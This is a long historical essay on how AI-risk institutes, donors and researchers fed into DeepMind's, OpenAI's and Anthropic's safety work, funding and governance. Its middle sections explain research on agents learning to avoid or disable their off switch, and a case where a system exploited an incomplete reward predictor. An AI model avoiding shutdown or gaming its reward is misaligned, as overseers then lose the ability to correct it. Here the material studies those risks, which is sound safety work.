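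Leike later led DeepMind's agent alignment team, one of three teams in its technical AGI group, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast. MDWiki's *Jan Leike* records that he moved to OpenAI in 2021, began co-leading its Superalignment project with Ilya Sutskever in 2023, and joined Anthropic in May 2024. If the fellowship did steer him towards safety, it had a large effect for the cost of half a year's salary. DeepMind would probably have hired him anyway, though perhaps for a different job.

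### Policy staff, affiliates and interns

FHI's contribution to the labs' policy staff is easier to credit, because in 2016 few other places trained people in the governance of advanced AI. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* describes Brundage modelling openness in AI with game theory and organising a workshop on how bad actors might use the technology. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had confirmed that they would send people. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read 2018 report whose authors included OpenAI staff. OpenAI hired Brundage the same year. Without FHI, he probably would not have made those contacts or worked on that subject.

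Allan Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale and an FHI associate. He and Carrick Flynn of FHI started a research group on the global politics of AI, which had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers by the end of 2016. Most of them earned little or nothing from it. FHI wrote that it was recruiting an international relations specialist from a top American university, evidently Dafoe. He later ran FHI's governance centre until DeepMind hired him. The centre, GovAI, is now independent, and its annual report for 2025 still lists Google DeepMind among the places people from its programmes have gone.

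Not every link was a move to a lab safety team. In 2017 Nick Bostrom became one of six external fellows of DeepMind's new ethics research group, which had eight staff, according to an article reposted by The Dots. He kept his job in Oxford, and the group was not a safety team. Leike remained an FHI associate after he left for DeepMind, so for some years both organisations could list him. Daniel Filan, a 2016 intern on the FHI programme run by Owain Evans, went on to a doctorate at CHAI.

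Regular contact between FHI and DeepMind may have mattered as much as any researcher's move to a lab. By 2016, researchers from the two were meeting weekly and holding a monthly seminar on AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. At one seminar, Orseau presented his work on models of learning systems, and Evans led a discussion of the paper from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley on cooperative games between people and machines. DeepMind's staff were learning about Berkeley's research through FHI before CHAI had produced any graduates.

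### Safely interruptible agents

The best-known result of this collaboration is *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), in which Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI studied how to keep a machine from learning to avoid its off switch. Newspapers called it Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI, which was misleading because the switch itself is easy to install.

They imagined a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because its owners think carrying is more important. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it inside, which earns it nothing. An attempt to carry a box therefore earns an average of 0.5, less than sorting. The owners only wanted to keep the robot dry, but they have taught it to stay indoors. A more capable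 machine might learn to disable its shutdown button.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, rather than as an event in its surroundings. When the operator sends the signal, a separate rule such as "stop moving" determines the robot's actions. They call a way of learning safely interruptible if the robot still learns the behaviour that would be best without any further interruptions.

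Some standard methods pass this test and others fail it. Q-learning and Sarsa are two textbook methods that keep a score, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for taking each action *a* in each situation *s*. The score estimates how much reward will follow. After each step, both methods adjust the old score towards a new estimate:

- **Q-learning:** *r* + γ × the highest score of any action available in the new situation
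- **Sarsa:** *r* + γ × the score of the action the robot actually takes in the new situation

Here *r* is the reward the robot has just received and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot scores 0 for going outside, 1 for carrying a box and 0 for standing still while shut down, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. With Q-learning, the estimate for going outside is 1 whether or not it rains, because carrying a box is the best available action. With Sarsa, the estimate is 1 in dry weather and 0 in the rain, which averages 0.5. If sorting scores 0.6, the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

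Unlike Sarsa, Q-learning can learn about the best behaviour while the robot is doing something else, so an operator can impose other actions without distorting what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change fixes Sarsa. The update uses an action that the robot's own rule would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed.

They also proved that even a perfectly rational planner can have an incentive to avoid interruption. In their example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, a machine can earn 0.9 at every step for ever, which is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can also take a route that earns 1 at every step, worth 2, but on which it may be interrupted. If it is interrupted at least half the time and loses that step's reward, this route is worth at most 1 for the first step, 0.25 for the second and 0.5 for all the rest, or 1.75 in total. A machine that plans for interruptions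 therefore chooses to earn 0.9 at every step, where it can't be interrupted.

These results only guarantee what happens in the long run. An operator who always stopped the robot outside might keep it from ever learning about the outside, so Orseau and Armstrong let it ignore some signals at first and obey more reliably over time. A button that sometimes fails while the robot is least experienced isn't much use in an emergency. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the proofs also assume that the robot can get from any situation back to any other, so they don't cover irreversible accidents. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether their fix would work for policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of scores. Labs have since used such methods to train many of their language models.

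"Safely Interruptible Agents" showed in theory that even an idealised learner, too demanding for any real computer to run, could be safely interruptible in a very large class of environments. The paper offered this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent machine would resist shutdown. It does show that a highly capable machine need not resist. But a machine that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to protect its shutdown button, and might break it by accident while doing something else.

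FHI counted more than a hundred media articles that mentioned *Safely Interruptible Agents*, and both Hassabis and Legg pinned tweets about it. Several organisations could claim some credit for the paper. FHI called Armstrong its Alexander Tamas Fellow, after the investor whose initiative supported AI research there. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) introduced him as a MIRI research associate. FLI listed the paper among the publications from its grants. Orseau had been writing about machines that tamper with their own rewards since at least 2011, well before FHI and DeepMind began their regular meetings.

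### What MIRI supplied

Armstrong's title shows why MIRI's contribution to the labs is easy to overestimate, since he worked at FHI and has never been a full-time MIRI researcher. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* lists MIRI next to FHI as a source of key researchers who went to DeepMind and OpenAI by the end of 2016, but does not name them. Nobody in the table came from MIRI's research staff. That staff grew from four in March 2015 to seven at the end of 2016, while the moves were supposedly happening. New recruits could have hidden some departures, but a group that small could hardly have lost several leading members unnoticed.

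MIRI worked mainly with people who had jobs elsewhere. From about 2012 it invited mathematicians and computer scientists to roughly week-long workshops on its research problems in logic and decision theory. One of the first produced a 2013 paper by Christiano, Yudkowsky and two others on how a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Ramana Kumar wrote a paper with MIRI's Benya Fallenstein about programs that reason about their own proofs, the subject of his later FLI grant. Leike, while at FHI, wrote one with Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor on an old puzzle in game theory, in which players can learn about each other only if each has considered that the other may be as clever as they are.

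Three of the safety researchers in the table had published with MIRI, but none of the three had worked there. All three were good enough at mathematics to have had other options. The collaborations probably kept them interested in the problem and gave them colleagues who took it seriously, but this is a much weaker claim than saying MIRI trained them.

MIRI put more effort into meetings in 2016. Ten of its members went to Oxford in May for a week-long workshop on the control problem. MIRI and FHI then held a 22-day colloquium in Berkeley, which Leike and Krakovna attended before joining DeepMind. More than fifty people from 25 institutions came to the colloquium, but only about fifteen attended a typical talk or workshop day.

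From 2015 MIRI also ran a summer fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley charity that taught reasoning skills. The two later held short workshops on AI risk for programmers. These programmes mostly reached students and people early in their careers. Some participants may have taken safety jobs afterwards, but most of the labs' best-known safety staff were already established researchers.

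MIRI's training and its researchers' views, as well as its size, help explain why it would supply few people to the labs. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview from his time at DeepMind, Leike said that the safety team would love to hire more people with a machine-learning doctorate or equivalent experience. MIRI's programmes taught a different subject. Its researchers also doubted that studying existing systems would solve the problem, so they had little reason to take jobs doing that.

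MIRI influenced the labs more through its ideas than through staff who moved to them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong built on two papers from 2015. In one, Armstrong described compensating a machine so that it loses nothing when somebody interferes. In the other, he and MIRI's researchers applied this to machines whose goals people may later want to change. Orseau and Armstrong made the machine indifferent to interference without compensation, using methods that machine-learning researchers already knew.

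### CHAI's graduates

The Center for Human-Compatible AI had the most conventional way of producing researchers. Stuart Russell started it at Berkeley in August 2016 with a grant of about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Rice's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* records that Open Philanthropy had given it more than $17.1 million by June 2022. The same page lists nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Jaan Tallinn's money, and about $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the money from these three donors.

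Russell's *CHAI 2022 Progress Report* lists nine faculty investigators, about 25 doctoral students and five staff, besides affiliated professors, postdoctoral researchers and interns. CHAI was by then several times larger than MIRI's research staff had been in 2016, and its students earned Berkeley doctorates, which lab recruiters would recognise.

The students mostly worked on machines that are uncertain about what people want. This gives another answer to the off-switch problem: Orseau and Armstrong make the robot indifferent to interruption, while Russell's group gives it a reason to defer to its owner's judgement. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2 to its owner (invented figures), and switching itself off is worth 0. If it acts, the average result is 0. If it lets the owner decide, the owner allows the action when it is good and switches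 the robot off when it is bad, so the average result is half of +2, which is 1. The robot does better by leaving the off switch working. The advantage disappears once the robot is certain that the action is good, and if the owner makes bad decisions, the robot may do better by ignoring them.

Few of the graduates took this work to a lab. Russell's report lists six people who finished at CHAI between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Rohin Shah joined DeepMind as a research scientist, and the others went to MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State University and the self-driving car company Cruise. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) lists four graduates for the following year. Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, Adam Gleave went to a new safety research company called FAR.ai, and the other two took university posts. Of the ten graduates, two went to DeepMind and none to OpenAI.

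The proportion is higher than for most university departments of the time, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's money was flowing quickly into the labs' safety teams. CHAI (2021) also congratulated a research engineer, Cody Wild, on joining Google Research, which was not a safety team. The labs' safety teams were already several years old when the first of these graduates arrived, so although Shah has become one of DeepMind's leading safety researchers, CHAI could not have helped to start the group he joined.

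Russell also wanted his way of building AI to become mainstream rather than stay inside what he called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". A graduate who becomes a professor does more for that goal than one who joins a lab's safety team, because a professor trains other people. Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton. A count of CHAI's own alumni would miss any of their students who later went to the labs.

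Counting everyone connected with CHAI would overstate how many safety researchers it supplied to the labs. Pieter Abbeel, one of its senior professors, worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. OpenAI's *Welcome Pieter and Shivon* announced that he would work on ways for machines to learn without being given rewards or labels, which is research on making AI more capable. He had been advising OpenAI since before its founding. People also moved from the labs to CHAI. The centre's 2023 report lists Nisan Stiennon, first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on learning to summarise from human feedback, among its students and recent graduates.

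### Learning from human preferences

The most influential research these people did together was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the June 2017 paper with the back-flipping robot. Karnofsky cited it as evidence of OpenAI's safety work. Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI wrote it with Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic at DeepMind, and Tom Brown. The paper addressed the community's worry about badly specified goals. People can usually recognise good behaviour even when they can't define it, so the researchers had people judge a system's behaviour and had a machine work out the scoring rule from those judgements.

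Three processes run at the same time. The system tries things out in its environment and learns to get a high score from a neural network called the reward predictor. People compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of what the system has done, and can also call the two clips equally good or impossible to compare. The predictor learns from these answers, and its new scores go back to the system.

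To learn from a choice between two clips, the predictor needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Christiano and colleagues used a standard one from the 1950s. If the predictor gives the clips total scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

*e*^*R*₁ ÷ (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂)

With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%, and with equal scores it is 50%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training changes the predictor's scores until the chances it gives match the choices people made. The researchers also assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps one careless answer from distorting the scores.

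To save people's time, the researchers trained several predictors and mostly asked about pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed. This approach was crude, and on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

| Task | Comparisons | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Mostly contractors | Nearly as good as training on the real score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Mixed; better than the real score on one game |
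| Robot doing back flips | 900, under an hour | The authors | Flipped and landed upright repeatedly |
| Robot running on one leg | 800, under an hour | The authors | Learned it |
| Racing game, staying level with other cars | About 1,300 | The authors | Managed it for much of the time |

Contractors had only a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison, so the experiments with real people needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. They judged less than 1% of what the systems did. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that five hours of labour at the American minimum wage cost about $36 and computing about $25. The result that mattered most for later uses was that human judgement now cost roughly as much as computing.

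Training on human judgements sometimes worked better than training on a game's official score. In the racing game Enduro, a beginner almost never overtakes a car by accident and so gets no points to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Human judgements worked less well on Q\*bert, where the system failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the method never matched training on the real score, even with error-free simulated judges.

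The evidence had weaknesses. The researchers ran the version with human judges only once per task, but compared it with averages of three or five runs. An author supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks. New behaviours, such as the back flip, had no official score, so the people who had trained the robot judged success by whether the video looked right.

One experiment illustrates the worry about badly specified goals. The researchers used simulated judges and collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the system learned to score well on an incomplete predictor of their judgements. In Pong it learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep judging while the system learns. This is a practical fix when people can follow the system's behaviour, but it is less reassuring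 when the behaviour is too complicated for them to assess, which was the problem Christiano had told FLI he wanted to solve.

### Whose idea it was, and what came of it

The method came from academic researchers outside the AI risk community, who had been training systems on human comparisons since at least 2011. Christiano and colleagues said they followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour's group. They made it work with deep learning, on much harder tasks. The AI risk community contributed a reason to want the method and several of the people who developed it. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom and Russell on the danger of badly specified goals, and described their system as a special case of the cooperative game from Russell's group. They also pointed to work Leike had done with Evans and others at FHI for a better way of choosing which questions to ask. Evans,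 Krakovna and Orseau read drafts.

The labs employed at least five of the six authors and had the deep learning expertise the work depended on. OpenAI's software ran the test environments. Nobody at an institute in 2017 could have done the project on the same scale, so the argument for putting safety researchers inside labs looks strong in this case.

Some of the authors continued this work. In 2018, Leike, Legg and Amodei helped combine human preferences with demonstrations of play on Atari games, and Leike and Legg set out a long-term research plan based on the idea. At OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei helped Stiennon's team train a language model to summarise text in 2020. Leike and Christiano worked together again on the 2022 InstructGPT paper. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched later that year, used a similar method. Academic researchers took the idea in other directions. *Reinforcement Learning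 from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), for example, deals with disagreement among judges, which Christiano and colleagues had suggested as one reason for their weaker Atari results.

People in the AI risk community helped to develop a method for controlling AI that also helped to make AI a mass-market product. The method made language models follow instructions more reliably, which customers wanted as much as safety researchers did. Even without a safety team, OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to develop something like it eventually, though perhaps a few years later.

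Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on AI standards for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety practices across all of OpenAI, including the company. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

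## Anthropic's founding team and first investors

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He had been one of the two members of its safety team in 2017. According to OpenAI (2020), he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. They founded it as Anthropic in early 2021, and two of the AI risk community's main donors helped fund it.

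### Who left

AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine others left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Readers of a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, used Twitter and LinkedIn to identify others who left, including Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. Jacob Jackson also left, but to start his own project. Anthropic has seven co-founders, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists them as the Amodeis, Brown, Clark, McCandlish, Olah and the physicist Jared Kaplan.

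The team that left OpenAI to found Anthropic had worked on building powerful models as well as on safety. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) listed the team's earlier research, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper on learning from human preferences, and work on interpretability, which studies what the parts of a neural network are doing. The list also included GPT-3, then the most powerful language model in the world, and the "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing. Often the same people did both kinds of work. Brown, for instance, worked on the human-preferences paper and then on GPT-3. When the team left, OpenAI lost many of the people who knew best how to build large models, as well as some who worried about them.

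OpenAI kept some of its safety researchers when Anthropic's founders left. Paul Christiano stayed into 2021, then left to found the Alignment Research Center instead of joining Anthropic. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind that year to lead OpenAI's alignment work.

None of the seven co-founders came from MIRI, FHI or CHAI. Their ties to the community were personal and went back years. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei first bonded over philanthropy as doctoral students, while sharing a car to a fellowship event. Dario and Daniela Amodei had lived with Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, who was on OpenAI's board when they left the company.

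### Why they left

The founders' explanations have changed in emphasis. In 2021 the Financial Times, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, cited two people familiar with the split who said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's $1 billion investment. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Amodei described Anthropic as an attempt to build a more trusted model. By June 2026 he was much blunter, telling Bloomberg that he had disagreed with OpenAI about safety but that this alone was "not sufficient to leave", according to The Free Press Journal's *'India's AI Summit Was Extremely Disorganised'*. He said he left because he no longer believed that its leaders were honest or wanted what they said they wanted. The Decoder reports that he had led the GPT-3 project but felt that people above him made the decisions on governance, safety studies and releases.

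A Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026, shows that much of the quarrel was about power and credit. In 2017 Greg Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. He later fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project, and was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman would meet Barack Obama without him. In 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of getting colleagues to send the board complaints about him, but the Amodeis denied doing so. When Altman visited Amodei at home to ask him to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and refused to work with Brockman.

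These accounts are compatible, because somebody who thinks a lab could cause a catastrophe will care a great deal about who runs it. But none of the sources is neutral. Amodei gave his harshest explanation while running OpenAI's main rival, and the Journal relied on current and former employees of both companies.

Amodei's team had some power at OpenAI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese version of an article in The Information, reports that before GPT-3's training began, his safety team feared that the model might reach AGI, and that this fear delayed Microsoft's investment by months. Amodei also pushed for reviews of whether publishing a result would be dangerous, at a time when OpenAI encouraged staff to share their research. The people who left gave up this influence in exchange for control of their own lab.

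In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

### The first $704 million

Anthropic announced its first funding round, $124 million, on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had once held about 1% of DeepMind, led it. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Polaris Ventures), a grantmaker with links to effective altruism. Moskovitz invested under his own name, not through Open Philanthropy. The round was almost as large as the $130.5 million in total donations that OpenAI's non-profit had received in its first four years.

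Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round, in April 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. The investors Anthropic named also included two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, along with Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic had about 40 staff, so it raised about $14.5 million per employee.

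The founders could probably have raised the 2021 money elsewhere, because they had built GPT-3 and a well-known outsider like Schmidt was willing to invest. The second round would have been harder to replace, since few investors in early 2022 would have put over half a billion dollars into a company with 40 people and no product on sale. Google, Salesforce and Amazon had all invested by September 2023, but by then they had seen from ChatGPT what such a company could sell. The community's money therefore probably gave Anthropic a year or more to train large models before commercial investors were ready to pay for them.

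### What the investors could and couldn't do

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove them, but Anthropic's first investors agreed in advance to give up part of this power. According to Anthropic, the 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect some of the directors, starting in 2023. Anthropic says it had been developing the committee since its founding, so the founders seem to have wanted it as much as Tallinn did. His contribution may have been to accept terms that an ordinary venture capitalist would have resisted.

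Bankman-Fried's firms invested about $500 million, most of Anthropic's second funding round. Amodei has since said that he saw enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, having used its customers' deposits. The bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, a state investment fund in Abu Dhabi.

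Tallinn invests in labs to displace money from investors who don't care about AI risk, but administrators who must repay creditors have to sell their shares to whoever pays well. An investor's concern for safety does not pass to the shares' next owner, so it can have a lasting effect only through a company's rules or the people who run it.

The community also had someone on the board. Luke Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, was an Anthropic director until 2024.

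### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 the committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may legally weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Public benefit status lets directors put safety first, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to replace them if they don't.

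The Trust was meant to supply that power. When Anthropic completed its third funding round, it created a class of stock, Class T, that only the Trust can hold. The stock earns nothing, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number they can elect grows as time passes and the company raises money, and Anthropic promised that it would be a majority within four years. Trustees can't have a financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, in consultation with the company.

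Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. All of them had some connection to effective altruism or the AI risk community.

| First trustee | Job in 2023 | Connection | Left the Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center | Former OpenAI safety researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy | 2024 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | Founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money; once worked at FHI | 2023 |
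| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Ran an umbrella charity for effective altruist projects | 2026 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action | Ran a global health charity that GiveWell had recommended | 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell | Still chair |

Bahl and Shah came from the part of the movement that works on global poverty, so only Christiano and Matheny had worked on AI risk for long. Only Christiano had done technical safety research. Since then the Trust has moved towards government and economics. According to Anthropic, Shah's fellow trustees by July 2026 were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. This group may well be better at standing up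 to a chief executive than the first five would have been. But the trustees no longer include a safety researcher they could consult when deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, choosing Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

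Others can also override the Trust. From the start, a supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, though Anthropic did not give the required percentage in its 2023 announcement. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that when the company prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it gave its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Employees received a class of stock that votes only on certain matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

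If thezvi is right, Anthropic's share structure allows for something like the staff revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the trustees or the staff are more likely to be careless about safety in a crisis. Still, outsiders know far more about the Trust than they ever learned about the ethics board that Google promised DeepMind, because Anthropic has published the trustees' names and powers.

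### Karnofsky's new employer

Karnofsky stopped running Open Philanthropy in 2023 to concentrate on AI, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Wikipedia's *Holden Karnofsky* describes him as a member of the technical staff who works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models. His wife is president of Anthropic, which is OpenAI's main competitor. He had earlier held a seat on OpenAI's board, which came with a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy. He probably has more influence over safety practices at Anthropic than he had as one of OpenAI's five directors, but he can no longer judge Anthropic as an outsider.

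Anthropic's leaders keep some distance from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it rather outdated. But the company doesn't hide the connection. When Robinson left the Trust in January 2026, its announcement gave his title as chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism and quoted his praise for its leaders. Critics think the distance is mostly for show. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that its newly rich staff were effective altruists, "hiding in plain sight", or at least curious about the movement. Nobody can disprove that someone is hiding such views, so his description is weak evidence of how many effective altruists there are.

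Anthropic's leaders may now start to fund AI-risk organisations. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and charities are already preparing for the donations. If much of this goes to AI safety, institutes that are supposed to criticise the labs could depend on money from one lab's founders. Open Philanthropy also funded OpenAI's critics, but it did not own the lab.

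### More safety research, or one more competitor

Anthropic argues that it can't do good safety research without the most advanced models, which it can only afford if it succeeds commercially. It also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals have to copy the practices of a more careful company.

There is some evidence for both parts. By its second funding round, Anthropic had worked out some of what happens inside small language models and released a dataset that other labs could use to train models on human preferences. Meanwhile, OpenAI rebuilt its alignment team under Leike, so there were two such groups instead of one. When OpenAI's team broke up in 2024, Leike went to Anthropic. Safety researchers who resign in protest can still get a salary and computers at a second lab, which makes their threat to resign more credible. As for the race to the top, in September 2026 Amodei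 committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had pledged to match this. It is too early to know whether either company will give the evaluators any real power.

The critics' case also rests on what Anthropic has done since. In 2020 its founders expected to do more research than product development. By September 2026 it had about 5,300 staff and had taken in $16.8 billion in revenue in three months, and thezvi puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. These figures don't show what share of its work is for the public good, but a company with obligations that large has to keep selling. Tallinn feared from the beginning that he was helping AI labs multiply, the same objection people made to Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant.

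Anthropic did not start the race between AI labs, since OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 months before Amodei left and launched ChatGPT before Anthropic had a public product. His departure may even have slowed OpenAI for a while. But Anthropic has probably sped up the race since then, because such a successful rival gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release models sooner. In September 2026 Amodei said "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, however, the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He writes that the prospectus also makes recursive self-improvement, the danger that first worried Tallinn, the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

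## How much of the labs' safety work the community can be credited with

Seb Farquhar made an early attempt to measure the whole field of AI safety. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism published in February 2017, he estimated that everyone working explicitly on the subject spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. By his reckoning the labs spent nothing in 2014 and about a quarter of the total two years later. His breakdown, in millions of dollars, was:

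| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| FHI, with its joint Oxford-Cambridge centre | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| DeepMind | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Google Brain | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Everyone else, mainly FLI's grant winners | 0 | 0 | 2.01 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

In 2016, when DeepMind and OpenAI started hiring safety researchers, most of the community's new money came from FLI's grants, which went mainly to universities.

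### What the estimates rest on

The labs' figures are the least reliable. Farquhar talked to some of their researchers and to other people in the field, guessed how much time each researcher spent on safety, and multiplied by $300,000 a year, a very loose estimate of what a researcher cost a company, including computing and overheads. At the end of 2016 he thought DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain between half a researcher and one and a half each, while MIRI had seven.

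Some of the spending figures are probably too high. OpenAI is listed as spending $150,000 in 2015, enough to fund a half-time researcher for the whole year, but it launched on 11 December. Most of DeepMind's safety staff arrived at the end of 2016. If one researcher worked there all year and three more for the last two months, DeepMind spent about $450,000, not $1 million. That correction alone would cut the labs' share of the field's spending in 2016 from 24% to about 17%.

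Counting money also exaggerates the effect of moves from institutes to labs, because the field gains a researcher only if the institute fills the vacancy. If a researcher living on a $30,000 grant joins OpenAI, measured spending rises by $270,000. Farquhar thought a tenfold rise was about right for someone who had been lightly funded. The rise would be much smaller for someone from MIRI, which spent about $250,000 per research fellow, including all its other costs.

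Farquhar's count for the end of 2016 probably consists of seven people: Laurent Orseau, Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna and Pedro Ortega at DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano at OpenAI, and Chris Olah at Google Brain. All but Orseau, Ortega and possibly Olah had earlier ties to the community's institutes or donors, so the community can claim some part in the careers of about half the labs' first safety researchers, or fewer if one leaves out Amodei, who traced his interest mainly to his work on speech recognition.

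Later counts cover a much larger field but involve just as much guesswork. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that about 300 people were doing technical research and 100 were working on policy and other non-technical questions. Its author cut the figure for one group, Epoch, from ten people to four, and a commenter pointed out that FLI's website named only about two researchers. Counts at the labs depend heavily on how one defines safety work. A narrow count gives OpenAI 15 technical safety researchers in 2025, whereas Zico Kolter gave a figure of about 200 at the 2026 trial.

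Estimates of funding vary almost as much. The effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, roughly six times Farquhar's total for the whole field in 2016. Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund awarded about $32 million for AI safety between February and August 2022, though some of the money may never have arrived because FTX went bankrupt that November.

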